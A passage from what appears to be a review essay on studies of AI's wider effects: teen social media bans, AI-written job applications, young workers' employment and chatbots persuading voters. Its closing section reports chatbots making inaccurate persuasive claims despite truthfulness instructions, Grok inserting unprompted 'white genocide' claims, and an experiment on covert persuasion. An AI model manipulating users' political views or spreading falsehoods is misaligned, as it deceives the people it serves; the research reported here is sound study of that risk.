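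In an ordinary trial, researchers can correct for low compliance by scaling up the result to estimate the effect on those who complied. Allcott and colleagues did this to account for people who logged back in to Facebook. The correction assumes that the assignment doesn't affect people who ignore it. That may not hold under Australia's restrictions, because a 14-year-old who keeps her account may still be affected when some of her friends lose theirs. She may be more isolated online, or she may see more of them in person. The effect may also depend on whether enough of a friend group leaves for the rest to follow, in which case a large fall in use could have a large effect even if a small fall had almost none.

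Choosing a comparison group is also difficult. A difference-in-differences study could compare under-16s with teenagers just above the limit, but the two groups attend the same schools and follow each other online. If 15-year-olds leave and their 16-year-old friends also benefit, the study underestimates the benefit. Using teenagers in other countries avoids most of that problem, but Britain, France, Spain and several others have moved towards similar laws and may not remain unrestricted for long.

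The government has compared the restrictions to minimum drinking ages, according to iTnews' *Gov defends social media ban after study shows most teens still online* (2026). A law can be worthwhile even if many people evade it, but researchers cannot use this one to study a generation growing up without social media unless most of that generation complies. Felton adds that the platforms would affect younger teenagers through older ones even if every under-16 left.

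The restrictions also combine two treatments. Teenagers who already had accounts have to quit, while younger children may never join. If early use leaves lasting effects, the second group should benefit more. But a child who was ten when the law took effect will not turn 16 until about 2031, several years after the regulator's study ends. Compliance may be higher by then, but researchers will also have to separate the effects of the restrictions from those of everything else that has changed in teenagers' lives.

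## AI-written applications on Freelancer.com

In a job market, what helps one applicant can hurt another. Hiring outcomes are also easier to measure than trust or distress, because online job platforms record who applied, what price they asked and whom the employer chose. Three studies of such platforms examine writing help ranging from a spelling and grammar checker in 2021 to an AI tool that writes the whole cover letter.

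### A trial of writing help for new jobseekers

*Algorithmic Writing Assistance on Jobseekers’ Resumes Increases Hires* (Wiles, Munyikwa and Horton, 2023) studied 480,948 people who registered on a large online job market in June and July 2021. The platform gave a random half of them writing software while they filled in their profiles, which serve as résumés. The software underlined mistakes and suggested corrections but could not write text of its own.

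Many people never finished registering, so the main analysis covers the 194,700 whose written profiles the platform approved. Résumés in the treatment group contained about 5% fewer errors. Within 28 days, 3.34% of the treatment group had found work, compared with 3.09% of the control group, a gain of 0.25 percentage points, or 8% (95% confidence interval 3% to 13%). Treated jobseekers sent no more applications and asked for no more money than the control group, so the gain came from how employers responded to their profiles.

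Wiles and colleagues consider two reasons why employers might prefer good writing. The "clarity view" is that good writing helps them understand what an applicant can do. The "signaling view" is that good writing is a sign of ability, in which case software that improves anyone's writing would lead employers to hire weaker workers and regret it. Employers privately rated treated workers 8.56 out of 10 on average and control workers 8.63, a difference that chance could explain. The researchers take this as evidence for the clarity view.

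The ratings are weaker evidence than they seem, since only about one in 14 of the treated workers who found a job did so because of the software. If those extra workers had been a standard deviation (2.4 points) worse, the treated group's average rating would have fallen by only about 0.18 points. The estimated fall was 0.08 points, with a standard error of 0.08. The researchers calculate a chance of just under 10% that the extra workers were that much worse.

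### If every applicant had the help

The trial measures b, the effect on one jobseeker of having the software herself. The effect of giving it to everyone depends on where the extra jobs came from. If employers would otherwise have left those jobs unfilled, c is zero and everyone could gain 8%. If the jobs would have gone to other newcomers, c cancels b, and giving everyone the software would not increase the number of jobs newcomers get as a group.

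The jobs may also have come from established workers on the platform. In that case, newcomers would still gain if all of them had the software, but not if established workers had it too. Wiles and colleagues say they cannot measure this displacement, which was substantial in the French job-placement trial. They expect it to be small and think it might even be welcome if it helps newcomers get started.

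Employers might also change how they read applications. They had little reason to in 2021, when the software removed one error in twenty from the profiles of some newcomers. If every applicant could produce excellent writing, employers might stop treating it as a sign of ability. Wiles and colleagues predict that writing tools will "ruin" writing as a signal of ability. Their trial could not detect this change because both groups applied to the same employers at the same time.

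### A cover-letter tool for some members

On 19 April 2023, Freelancer.com, one of the largest sites for short-term remote work, launched a button that writes a cover letter from the job description and the worker's profile. *Signaling in the Age of AI* (Cui, Dias and Ye, 2026) uses the launch to study both the workers who got the tool and the wider market.

The site offered the tool without advance notice to members on plans costing at least $8.95 a month. Employers could not see which workers had the tool or which letters it had written. The data cover 5.8 million bids (applications that name a price) for about 114,000 jobs in PHP programming and internet marketing between January and September 2023. After the launch, nearly two-thirds of the workers with access tried the tool, and it produced 16.8% of all letters.

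The researchers measured how closely a letter was tailored to a job by counting the words it shared with the job post, giving more weight to words that are rare elsewhere. Scores run from 0 to 1. For a job that involved adding horizontal scrolling to a website, an AI-written letter that restated the brief scored 0.54, and a boilerplate letter scored 0.001. A hasty human letter offering "Vertical Scrolling" scored 0.34, so the score captures shared keywords better than understanding of the job. Even so, before the launch, a letter that scored one standard deviation higher was 17% more likely to win the job.

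Access to the tool was not random. Members on the eligible plans had better reputations and sent about 19 bids per active week, compared with two for other workers. Cui and colleagues therefore compared workers with and without access using a difference-in-differences design. They kept only workers who had bid both before and after the launch and whose access did not change, which left 18,248 people.

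OpenAI had released GPT-4 a month before the tool's launch, and the two groups may have used it to different extents. The comparison assumes that any resulting gap had stopped changing by the launch.

Access made letters more tailored by 0.16 standard deviations. This result holds even if the two groups' trends diverged up to 38% more after the launch than they ever had before it. Access also raised the chance of a callback, meaning a private message from the employer, by 0.38 percentage points from a base of 7.37%, a 5.2% increase. The callback result fails the same check, and the researchers call it "not robust".

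Even a precise estimate of this kind would leave out c, because both groups were harmed if the tool made employers less impressed by tailored letters. In an appendix, Cui and colleagues show that their estimate equals the effect of having the tool in the post-launch market, plus any difference in how the wider changes affected the two groups. They think that difference is small because the groups had similar letters and success rates before the launch.

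### What happened to other people's letters

To study the wider changes, the researchers looked at which applicants employers contacted before and after the launch:

| What predicted a callback | Change in its predictive strength |
|---|---|
| Tailored letter, all applications | −52% |
| Tailored letter, written without the site's tool | −36% |
| Tailored letter, written with the site's tool | −70% |
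| Worker's reputation score | +22% |

Before the launch, workers whose letters were one standard deviation more tailored were about half a percentage point more likely to get a callback. Afterwards, the advantage was about a quarter of a point. It shrank within the first month, and fell by 51% among employers who had hired on the site before and by 29% among those who had not. After the launch, a more tailored letter also no longer detectably predicted who got the job.

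The second row of the table is the clearest evidence of a spillover. Workers who kept writing their own letters got less credit for tailoring them, apparently because other people were using an AI tool.

However, the site could detect only letters written with its own tool. Some of the letters in the second row probably came from ChatGPT, and employers may have learned to recognize those. The launch also affected every employer on the site at once, which left no comparison group. The timing suggests the tool was responsible, but general awareness of AI was growing in the same months.

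### How a cover letter can signal ability

Economists call a letter like this a costly signal, an idea Michael Spence set out in 1973. The letter can reveal ability even if writing it has nothing to do with the job, as long as able workers find it easier to write than others do.

Suppose a tailored letter is worth $3 to an applicant because employers favour people who send one. A good programmer easily sees what the job requires, so tailoring the letter takes her only $2 worth of time. A weak programmer has to puzzle over the post, which takes him $5 worth of time. So she tailors her letter and he sends a generic one. Employers who favour tailored letters therefore end up with better programmers, and have a reason to keep favouring those letters.

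Now suppose a tool writes a tailored letter for a few cents. The first weak programmer to get it gains nearly $3, and a trial conducted at that point would correctly show a benefit. Once everyone has the tool, good and weak programmers send equally tailored letters, so employers stop favouring such letters and the $3 disappears. The good programmer can't get it back by writing her own letter, because employers can't tell that she did.

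The launch fits this account in two ways. The tool gave the most help to workers whose earlier letters had been generic, which narrowed the differences between applicants. Workers also submitted more than three-quarters of the AI-written letters within a minute of clicking the button, so a tailored letter no longer showed that the applicant had spent time on the job post.

In *Making Talk Cheap*, Galdin and Silbert (2025) studied coding jobs on the same site with budgets of $30 to $250, posted between January 2021 and July 2024. They used a language model to grade each letter from 0 to 18, mainly on whether the worker had read and understood the job post. They also measured how long workers took to apply after opening the post, which averaged about a minute and a half before ChatGPT.

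Before ChatGPT, workers who spent longer on their application letters wrote higher-scoring ones, and if hired, they were more likely to complete the job with a five-star rating. A letter that scored one standard deviation higher improved a worker's chances of being hired as much as cutting her price by $26. By the spring and summer of 2024, that figure had fallen to $15, and higher-scoring letters no longer predicted five-star work. Among letters written with the site's own tool, those that took longer tended to score lower.

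Galdin and Silbert also found that, before ChatGPT, employers valued tailoring but did not detectably value correct grammar or a professional tone. This may help explain why Wiles and colleagues saw no fall in ratings. A worker using a grammar checker still has to show that she has understood a particular job, whereas the Freelancer.com tool does this for her.

### Simulating a market without signaling

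These results show that letters lost much of their value to employers, but not whether employers then hired worse workers. Galdin and Silbert built a structural model to find out. In such a model, researchers write down what each person is trying to achieve, estimate the unknown quantities from real choices, and calculate what people would choose under different conditions.

Each worker in the model chooses a price and how much effort to put into the letter, to maximize:

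expected gain = chance of winning the job × (price − cost of doing the job) − cost of writing the letter

Writing is more burdensome as effort increases, and less burdensome for more able workers. Employers see each applicant's price, letter, reputation, country and time of arrival. They infer ability from everything except the price, then hire the applicant with the best combination of expected ability and price, or hire nobody.

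The researchers estimated the model only on jobs posted before ChatGPT, in four steps:

1. They calculated how a worker's chance of winning a job depended on her price and effort.
2. They worked backwards from each worker's choices to the costs and ability that would make those choices the best ones. For example, if a worker spends eight minutes on a letter that barely improves her chances, writing must be cheap for her, so the model rates her as able.
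3. They calculated the average ability of workers who sent letters of each quality, and assumed that employers knew it.
4. They used actual hiring decisions to estimate how much employers would pay for ability. The answer was about $52 for one standard deviation.

They then simulated the market without the letters. Workers choose only a price, and employers judge ability from reputation and the other visible characteristics. Everything else, including the number of applicants and the work itself, stays as it was before ChatGPT, so the simulation isolates the loss of signaling from AI's other effects.

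Employers in this market hire workers in the top fifth by ability 19% less often and those in the bottom fifth 14% more often. More able workers tend to have slightly higher costs, perhaps because they have better uses for their time, so they find it harder to compete on price alone. The average winning bid falls by 5%, from $108.02 to $102.68.

Workers' total gains from the market fall by about 4%. Employers gain less than 1%, because lower prices more than make up for weaker hires. Total surplus, the combined gain of workers and employers, falls by 1%. A measure of the market's overall efficiency would therefore barely change, even though many jobs go to different people.

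### Comparing the simulation with the launch

The simulation predicts lower wages and slightly fewer hires. Cui and colleagues, however, saw no change after the launch in the share of jobs that led to an interview, a hire or a completed project, or in the prices that workers asked and received. The last column of the table shows how the coding jobs studied by Galdin and Silbert actually changed between the periods before and after ChatGPT's release:

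| | Simulation | First five months of the tool | Before and after ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of jobs that led to a hire | −1.5% | No visible change | −3% |
| Average winning bid | −5% | No visible change | −5% |
| Applications per job | Held fixed | No large increase | +117% |
| Hires from the top fifth by ability | −19% | Not measured | Not measured |

The hiring results do not really conflict, because the predicted fall is small. Employers filled roughly 27% of the jobs in the launch study, so a fall of 1.5% would be about 0.4 percentage points. Even with all the weeks before the launch pooled and all the weeks after it pooled, chance alone would typically move the difference between the two hiring rates by about 0.3 points, so the predicted change could easily be invisible on a graph of hiring rates.

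A 5% fall in wages would be easier to detect. The launch data contain about 31,000 hires, so if winning bids vary about as much as other bids, chance would typically move the average by a little over 1%. Since tailoring no longer predicted who was hired after the launch, much as in the simulation, a fall of that size should have been detectable. But the tailoring score measures only shared keywords. On the broader measure that Galdin and Silbert used, better letters still improved a worker's chances in 2024, though by less than before. If letters kept some of their value, the expected fall in wages is smaller than 5% and harder to detect.

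Five months may also have been too short for workers to change their prices. Over the longer period in the last column, the average winning bid did fall by about as much as the simulation predicts. This only weakly supports the model, because the number of applications per job more than doubled, from 29 to 63, and the added competition could lower prices by itself. AI may also have made coding faster, so that workers could afford to charge less.

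The two teams disagree more sharply about how much employers can learn from a worker's reputation. Cui and colleagues suggest that the market stayed stable because employers switched from letters to work histories. Galdin and Silbert estimate that reputation and other visible characteristics account for only about 3% of the variation in ability, which would make them a poor replacement for letters. Stable hiring totals don't show which team is right, because employers could fill just as many jobs with weaker workers.

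A better test would follow the individual workers whose ability Galdin and Silbert estimated from their behaviour before ChatGPT. If the model is right, workers in the top fifth should have lost work to those in the bottom fifth once letters became uninformative. If reputation is a good substitute for letters, each group's share of the work should have stayed about the same. AI coding tools complicate this test because they might help weaker programmers catch up. Introducing the cover-letter tool in some job categories months before others would help separate its effect from that of AI in general, if workers and employers seldom moved between categories.

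### The assumptions behind the simulation

No experiment could have produced the 19% figure, because it would have needed a second Freelancer.com on which letters stopped being informative and nothing else changed. A structural model supplies that comparison, including how everyone adjusts to everyone else. In the terms used for the trials, it estimates b + c for one mechanism. It also shows who gains and who loses, which the totals don't show. But its estimates depend on assumptions that the data can only partly check.

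The model's most important assumption is that effort reveals ability. The researchers have no separate test of a worker's skill, so they infer it from the time she spends on letters. But she might also take longer because she is slow or badly needs the job. The researchers adjust for workers who consistently need more time to write an equally good letter, and the link between effort and five-star ratings supports their interpretation. If effort is only a rough guide to ability, however, the "top fifth" includes many ordinary workers, and employers lose less from hiring fewer people in that group than the model estimates.

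The results also depend on how workers' ability relates to their costs. The estimated correlation is only 0.19, but it is why price competition works against able workers. If abler workers were cheaper to hire, employers could find them by choosing low bids, and losing the letters would do little harm. The cost estimates look imperfect, since they imply that more than a quarter of workers would pay to be hired. Galdin and Silbert attribute this to workers accepting a loss on one job to build a reputation for later ones, a motive their model leaves out.

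Employers in the model also have fewer ways to learn about applicants than real employers do. They do not treat a high price as a sign of quality, and they cannot interview applicants. On Freelancer.com, employers can message applicants and ask how they would do the job. If these conversations reveal ability well, the simulation overstates the damage.

Letters may also have stayed somewhat informative, even though tailoring no longer predicted who was hired. AI-assisted bids had an average 0.44% chance of winning the job. Cui and colleagues found that this chance was 0.29 percentage points higher when a worker spent about three minutes longer editing the AI draft. Workers may edit more when a job suits them, so this is not proof that editing helps. But it suggests that employers could still pick out some of the better applicants.

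The simulation assumes a fixed number of applicants, which could bias the result in the other direction. When applying takes almost no effort, people apply for more jobs, and employers read a smaller share of the applications. The simulation leaves out this congestion. Freelancer.com limits how many bids each member can send, which Cui and colleagues think may explain why the tool's launch did not greatly increase the number of applications. A job market without such limits could fare worse.

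Employers elsewhere also have less evidence besides the letter. Freelancer.com displays reviews of a worker's past jobs beside each application, so an employer who distrusts the letter can read those instead. Cui and colleagues point out that college applicants and people looking for a first job have no such record. If employers respond to AI-written letters by relying more on experience, these applicants may lose out even if they don't use AI.

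## Payroll records and young workers' jobs

Employers may also be offering fewer first jobs. Two large studies have examined whether AI is already reducing employment, and their results seem to conflict. In the United States, young people's employment has fallen well behind in the occupations where AI is most useful. In Denmark, early-career jobs have also declined in several of these occupations, but no faster at workplaces that adopted AI than at those that did not. Both studies compare one group of workers with another, so neither directly measures how many jobs AI has created or destroyed.

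### The gap in US payrolls

*Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses monthly records from ADP, which runs payrolls for American employers. The paper follows a fixed set of firms from January 2021 to June 2026, with between 3.5 and 5 million full-time employees each month.

They sort occupations into five groups by AI exposure, an estimate of how suited an occupation's tasks are to a language model. The ratings come from earlier research that used GPT-4 to assess those tasks. Software developers rank high and health aides rank low. Exposure describes what AI could do in a job, whether or not the employer uses it.

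OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Between then and June 2026, employment of 22-to-25-year-olds fell by about 11% in the two groups of jobs most exposed to AI and rose by about 10% in the other three. By June 2026, young workers' employment in the more exposed jobs was 19% lower than it would have been if it had kept pace with the less exposed jobs. This shortfall was 15% in July 2025.

Experienced workers show no comparable gap. Across all ages, employment in the sample grew by about 6%, and by about 4% in the most exposed group, so the payrolls show no widespread job loss. Firms hired fewer young workers for exposed jobs but did not dismiss them more often.

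Brynjolfsson and colleagues also used data on how people use Anthropic's model Claude. Young workers' employment fell in occupations where people mostly hand whole tasks to the model, but not in those where they mostly use it to support their own work. This difference is the study's most direct evidence that AI is involved, though the researchers describe their results as early indicators, not estimates of AI's causal effect.

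Government records show a similar pattern. Tucker (2026), in *You're (not) Hired*, grouped workers by industry and state and found that employment of 22-to-24-year-olds fell by 12% over ten quarters in the most exposed fifth and stayed stable in less exposed industries.

The size of the gap is less certain. Between 2022 and 2024, young workers' employment growth in the most exposed fifth of occupations trailed the least exposed fifth by 13 percentage points in the ADP data but by only 2 points in the American Community Survey, a large government survey. The survey's 95% confidence interval runs from a 5.5-point shortfall to a 1.1-point advantage. The two sources match closely for professional, information and financial firms and differ most for education, health and public administration. Changes in how the Census Bureau weights the survey may explain part of the difference. Brynjolfsson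 and colleagues warn that some jobs missing from their sample may have moved to firms outside it.

### The missing intercept

Even an exact measurement of the gap would not show the total effect. Suppose an economy has 100 exposed jobs and 100 less exposed ones, and only AI changes.

| | Exposed jobs | Less exposed jobs | Gap | All jobs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Losses spread | −10% | −4% | 6 points | −7% |
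| Displaced workers move | −10% | +2% | 12 points | −4% |

In the first case, people who lose exposed jobs spend less, so shops and restaurants cut staff. In the second, some of the people who lose exposed jobs take less exposed ones. The gap is twice as large in the second case, although fewer jobs disappear.

The comparison leaves out what economists call the missing intercept. If they plot each occupation's change in employment against its exposure to AI and fit a line, the slope shows how much worse exposed occupations did. The intercept is the line's height at zero exposure. It combines any effect AI had on all jobs with everything else that happened in the economy, and economists cannot separate the two with these data. Subtracting one group's change from another's removes the intercept, just as subtracting a control group's average removes *c* in the model used for trials.

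The US figures leave a wide range of possible totals. In November 2022, the two most exposed groups accounted for about 57% of young workers' jobs in the ADP sample. Their 11% decline nearly cancelled out against the 10% growth elsewhere, so young people's total employment fell by only 1.9%. Suppose AI caused the entire gap, and that both groups would otherwise have changed at the same rate:

- If AI had no effect on less exposed jobs, all young people's employment would have grown by 10% without it. AI then cost them jobs equal to about 12% of the November 2022 total.
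- If everyone whom AI kept out of an exposed job took a less exposed one, the total would have fallen by 1.9% anyway. AI then cost young people no jobs overall, though some may have ended up in worse ones.

The loss would exceed 12% if AI also reduced hiring in less exposed jobs.

*Young Workers in Jobs Exposed to Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2026) uses the Current Population Survey, the US government's monthly household survey, to compare young workers' employment in highly exposed jobs with their employment in other jobs. After subtracting the same comparison for older workers, it finds that young workers' employment in exposed jobs fell by about one-eighth in relative terms, even though the number of young people in those jobs hardly changed.

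Total employment in exposed occupations gives a partial check on whether employers replaced young workers with older ones. In *Advancing AI Capabilities and Evolving Labor Outcomes* (2025), which now includes data through the first half of 2026, Dominski and Lee found that employment of workers under 30 fell by about 8% for each standard deviation of exposure. For workers of all ages, the estimated fall was about 1.9%, with a standard error of about 1.5 percentage points. Workers under 30 hold a quarter of these jobs, so an 8% fall among them alone would lower total employment by about 2%. The estimate therefore gives no sign that older workers replaced them, but it is too imprecise to rule that out, and it is still a comparison between occupations.

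Any overall job loss appears to have been modest so far. Since 2022, unemployment has risen by 0.77 percentage points among the workers most exposed to AI and by 0.85 points among the least exposed, according to SIEPR, Stanford's economic policy institute. But unemployment statistics assign people to an occupation by their last job, so both figures leave out graduates who have never had a job.

Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, avoid this problem by counting all recent graduates, whatever job they hoped for. They found no spike in unemployment in the summer of 2026 compared with earlier summers, and no significant rise relative to older graduates or young people without degrees. Adding people who wanted a job but were not counted as unemployed did not change the result. This makes very large job losses less likely, but unemployment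 figures don't capture graduates who wanted to write software and now work in a shop, because they count as employed.

### Danish workplaces that adopted chatbots

A more direct approach is to find out who uses AI. Humlum and Vestergaard (2026), in *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, surveyed Danish workers in 11 highly exposed occupations, including software developers, accountants, journalists and teachers. About 25,000 people at 7,000 workplaces answered the main survey in late 2024. Statistics Denmark, the national statistics agency, linked their answers to official monthly records of earnings, hours and occupations.

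Where employers encouraged chatbot use, workers who used chatbots earned about 9% more than similar workers who did not. At other workplaces, the difference was about 4%. The records show that these gaps existed before ChatGPT was released in November 2022, so Humlum and Vestergaard used a difference-in-differences design to check whether the gaps had widened since then. They also compared workplaces that encouraged chatbot use with those that did not.

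All the estimates were close to zero, and precise enough to exclude fairly small effects in either direction:

| Outcome | Groups compared | Average effects excluded |
|---|---|---|
| Earnings and hours | Chatbot users and non-users | Above 2% |
| Total hours worked | Workplaces that encourage use and others | Above 2% |
| Share of staff aged 22 to 25 | Workplaces that encourage use and others | Above a third of a percentage point |

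Earnings did not change detectably even among people who used a chatbot daily or said it saved them over an hour a day. Chatbot users did change occupation more often, which shows that the method can detect an effect.

Early-career workers' share of jobs in the Danish occupations studied fell by about 0.6 percentage points, from roughly 8%, between October 2022 and December 2024. About 43% of workplaces encouraged chatbots. Even if each had suffered the largest decline consistent with the data, this would explain only 0.14 points of the fall, less than a quarter. Humlum and Vestergaard conclude that the firms adopting AI are not driving the decline.

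That conclusion is sound for the difference between adopters and other firms, but many employees at the other firms used chatbots too. Where employers did nothing to promote chatbots, 7% of workers used one daily, compared with 28% where employers encouraged use, bought a company chatbot and provided training. If the effect on employment is proportional to daily use, a 2% limit on the effect of this 21-point difference would still allow a fall of nearly 10% at a workplace where everyone used a chatbot every day.

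The data also end in December 2024, before companies began using AI agents widely. They cannot show whether the Danish results held over the next 18 months, when the American gap widened.

### How the Danish researchers looked for the missing part

Humlum and Vestergaard discuss the missing intercept by name, and give several reasons to think that chatbots had little effect on non-adopters:

- The 11 occupations kept a stable share of about 20% of all hours and earnings in Denmark.
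- In their model of the labour market, adopters affect other firms only by changing their own hiring or pay, and the data show no such change.
- When asked directly, 99.5% of people who had never used a chatbot said AI had not affected their earnings.

These checks make a broad effect on Danish pay or employment unlikely by the end of 2024, but they are weaker evidence about young workers. If workers aged 22 to 25 hold 8% of the jobs in these occupations, a 10% fall in their employment would lower the occupations' share of national hours by less than 0.2 percentage points. The survey also reached only people who had a job in one of the 11 occupations, so it missed people whom employers had decided not to hire.

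Firms may also stop recruiting juniors because they expect AI to do the work, whether or not they have adopted it. Humlum and Vestergaard acknowledge that this would push their estimates towards zero, and they mention such hiring freezes as a possible cause of the Danish decline. The freezes would still be part of AI's population-level effect, but comparing adopters with non-adopters would miss them. Comparing occupations by their exposure to AI could detect them.

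The American and Danish results are therefore compatible. *Generative AI*, an October 2026 article for the Banque de France by Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues, reports both patterns in France. Permanent hiring of young people there has fallen more in exposed occupations since late 2022, but total employment does not differ significantly between firms that use AI intensively and other firms. Either AI affects junior hiring across whole occupations, or something else has affected those occupations.

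### Interest rates, the pandemic and education

The most prominent alternative explanation is rising interest rates. Iscenko and Curto Millet, two economists at Google, point out in *Looking for the Ladder* (2026) that job advertisements in the occupations most exposed to AI peaked in March and April 2022, more than six months before ChatGPT's release. The US Federal Reserve had begun raising interest rates that March. They also doubt that companies could have reorganized around AI so quickly. Almost half of the fall in employment among young software engineers and customer service workers had happened by June 2023, two months before OpenAI launched a version of ChatGPT for large companies.

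They also explain why a general hiring freeze would look like a problem specific to young workers. Imagine an occupation with equal numbers of workers at every age from 22 to 65. If nobody is hired or dismissed for a year, everyone gets a year older. The occupation then has no 22-year-olds, so the 22-to-25 group has shrunk by a quarter, while older groups have stayed the same size because younger workers have aged into them.

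Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested several rival explanations by comparing occupations that were similar in other respects. The table shows how far young workers' employment growth in the most exposed fifth of occupations fell behind that in the least exposed fifth, at firms with records back to 2018.

| Adjusted for | Gap in growth, November 2022 to June 2026 |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 18 points |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | 18 points |
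| Remote work | 15 points |
| Share of workers with a degree | 9 points |
| All three | 8 points |

Adjusting for interest rates makes almost no difference. However, the measure of interest rate sensitivity comes from data before 2020 and mainly reflects goods-producing industries, so it may miss how the 2022 rate increases affected office work. Tucker used another method and found that interest rate shocks could account for up to a quarter of young workers' relative decline in employment.

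The timing also counts against interest rates as the main cause today, because the gap kept widening after rates stabilized and then fell. The 2022 hiring freeze cannot explain the recent gap through ageing alone, because by June 2026 nearly everyone who had been 22 to 25 when ChatGPT came out had left that age group. A hiring slowdown that continued for other reasons could still explain the recent gap.

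The pandemic makes it harder to choose a starting point. Young workers in the most exposed occupations did unusually well in 2020, gaining about 13 points on those in the least exposed, but they have since lost about 30. The first 13 or so points of that loss returned the groups to about their 2018–2019 position by November 2022. The remaining loss of about 17 points went beyond a return to normal.

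Education is the hardest explanation to separate from AI. Adjusting for the share of graduates halves the gap, and the gap is no longer statistically significant after all three adjustments. If the pandemic left recent graduates less well prepared, or demand for graduates fell for other reasons, the smaller estimate is better. But AI may be good at what graduates learn from textbooks, in which case the adjustment removes part of AI's effect.

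Researchers disagree about how much of AI's apparent effect on junior hiring is due to remote work. Lambert and Schindler, using online professional profiles, found that remote work accounted for much of it. Brynjolfsson and colleagues ran a very similar analysis on the payroll data and got the opposite result.

If young people in exposed jobs tend to work for firms that are struggling for other reasons, the payrolls could show a decline that has nothing to do with AI. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025) therefore compared more and less exposed workers of the same age within the same firm and month. The 16% relative decline reported in the November 2025 version of their paper comes from this comparison.

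The within-firm estimates have since become smaller and less stable. In the latest version, young workers' employment fell by about 7% in the most exposed group and 11% in the second most exposed, relative to the least exposed. When the researchers reapplied the sample rules of their first version, from August 2025, the estimate for the most exposed group fell from the original 11% to about 5% and was no longer statistically significant, though the estimate for the second group held up. They now emphasize the simple 19% shortfall, which needs fewer modelling choices but does not adjust for any of these rival explanations.

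The within-firm comparison also has a missing intercept, because it removes anything that affects all of a firm's young workers equally, including an expansion or contraction that AI caused.

Together, the studies give good evidence that young workers in occupations exposed to AI have fallen behind. AI is a plausible cause of part of the gap, especially the part that has opened since interest rates stopped rising. The size of that part depends heavily on how researchers treat education.

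### Why productivity trials cannot settle the question

Humlum and Vestergaard note that controlled experiments with AI assistants have found large productivity gains on particular tasks. These gains might seem to imply effects on employment.

Suppose 100 customer service agents each answer 10 queries an hour, and a trial correctly shows that an assistant raises this to 12.5. If customers keep sending 1,000 queries an hour, the company needs only 80 agents. If cheaper service leads the company to offer more support and queries rise to 1,250, it needs all 100. If they rise to 1,500, it needs 120. The trial result is the same in all three cases, but the number of jobs differs because it also depends on how demand responds.

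The company may also use the saved time for other work, so it may not need fewer people even if a worker becomes faster at one task. In the Danish survey, 85% of chatbot users said they spent the time saved on other tasks, and some had new tasks, such as checking AI output or detecting homework students had written with AI.

These trials also recruit people who already have jobs. In the payroll data, the decline came mainly from reduced hiring, so the people most affected would be applicants who were never hired and so could not have taken part. Giving the assistant to randomly chosen companies would show whether those companies hire fewer juniors. But displacement could distort the result if the companies with the assistant win customers from companies in the control group.

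## Chatbots that argue politics with voters

Candidates compete for votes, so a chatbot that wins a vote for one side often takes one from the other. In several trials, chatbots instructed to persuade have changed people's political opinions within minutes. A longer experiment in 2026 hid the persuasion inside ordinary chatbot use and found an effect about a tenth as large. None of these experiments measures the effect on an election, which also depends on how many voters have such conversations, how long the effects last and whether they favor the same side.

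### Six minutes with a persuasive chatbot

*Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025) reports experiments run during national election campaigns in the United States, Canada and Poland. American participants rated their preference on a scale from 0 (Kamala Harris) to 100 (Donald Trump), talked to a chatbot randomly assigned to argue for one of the two, and then rated their preference again.

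*AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion* (Bailey and Torres, 2025) describes an experiment in which more than 2,000 Americans talked with chatbots about politics for about six minutes. A pro-Harris chatbot moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards Harris. In Canada and Poland, the shifts were about 10 points.

Someone who moves from 90 to 86 on this scale still prefers Trump, so the researchers also asked people how they would vote if the election were that day. Among those who talked to the pro-Harris chatbot, the share who would vote for Harris rose by 2.1 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.2 to 3.1). The pro-Trump chatbot raised Trump's share by 1.4 points (0.6 to 2.3). In Canada, the chatbot that argued for Mark Carney raised his share by 5.0 points.

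Everyone in the American trial talked to a chatbot that argued for one candidate or the other. The 3.1-point gap in Harris's share between the two groups therefore measures the combined effect of two opposing chatbots, not the effect of one chatbot compared with none. Each candidate's supporters also rated themselves about two points more likely to vote, on a 100-point scale, if they had talked to their own candidate's chatbot rather than the rival's.

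David Rand, one of the researchers, told Scientific American that the American shift was "not a huge effect" but substantially bigger than he would expect from campaign ads. But a campaign can show an ad to people who never asked for it, while a conversation requires a voter willing to talk for six minutes.

*AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025) reports that about a third of the chatbot's persuasive effect remained after a month. Participants knew that the chatbot would try to persuade them, and Nature Asia (2025) cautions that the effects might not carry over to real politics.

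### Why the persuasive models were less accurate

Kobi Hackenburg and others published a much larger study in *Science* the same month. Nearly 77,000 people each discussed one of more than 700 political issues with one of 19 language models. The researchers varied the models, their instructions and their training to find out what made them persuasive.

The models persuaded people mainly by presenting many factual claims. Bailey and Torres note that this worked whether or not the claims were accurate. The methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate, so a campaign that trained a chatbot only to persuade could unintentionally spread more falsehoods. Similarly, when Lin and colleagues told the chatbot arguing for Pierre Poilievre in Canada to avoid facts and evidence, its effect on voting intentions fell from 9.8 points to about 2.9, measured against the group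 that talked to his rival's chatbot.

Vargiu and Nai point out that the chatbots in the election experiments made inaccurate claims despite instructions to be truthful, and that the inaccuracies were uneven because the models have more information about some subjects than others.

People who look something up for themselves seem to fare better. The UK AI Security Institute's *Do chatbots inform or misinform voters?* describes trials in which 2,858 people in the UK researched political issues with either a chatbot or a search engine. Both groups became better informed by almost exactly the same amount, even when the researchers had instructed the chatbots to be more persuasive. The result is reassuring about one person switching from search engines to chatbots. But the trials measured belief in true and false claims, and a chatbot can change someone's vote by presenting only the true claims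 that favour one side.

### Eight weeks of hidden persuasion

A company trying to influence its users would probably not tell them. In May 2025, the chatbot Grok began inserting claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into conversations about baseball and sinus treatments. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested how much a subtler attempt could shift users' views.

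The researchers built their own chatbot service, which ran on commercial models and offered web search, file uploads and a voice mode. They emailed nearly five million registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota. Participants used the service for four weeks so that they would become familiar with it and trust it. The researchers then randomly assigned 3,160 of them to three groups and filed their analysis plan before collecting any outcomes.

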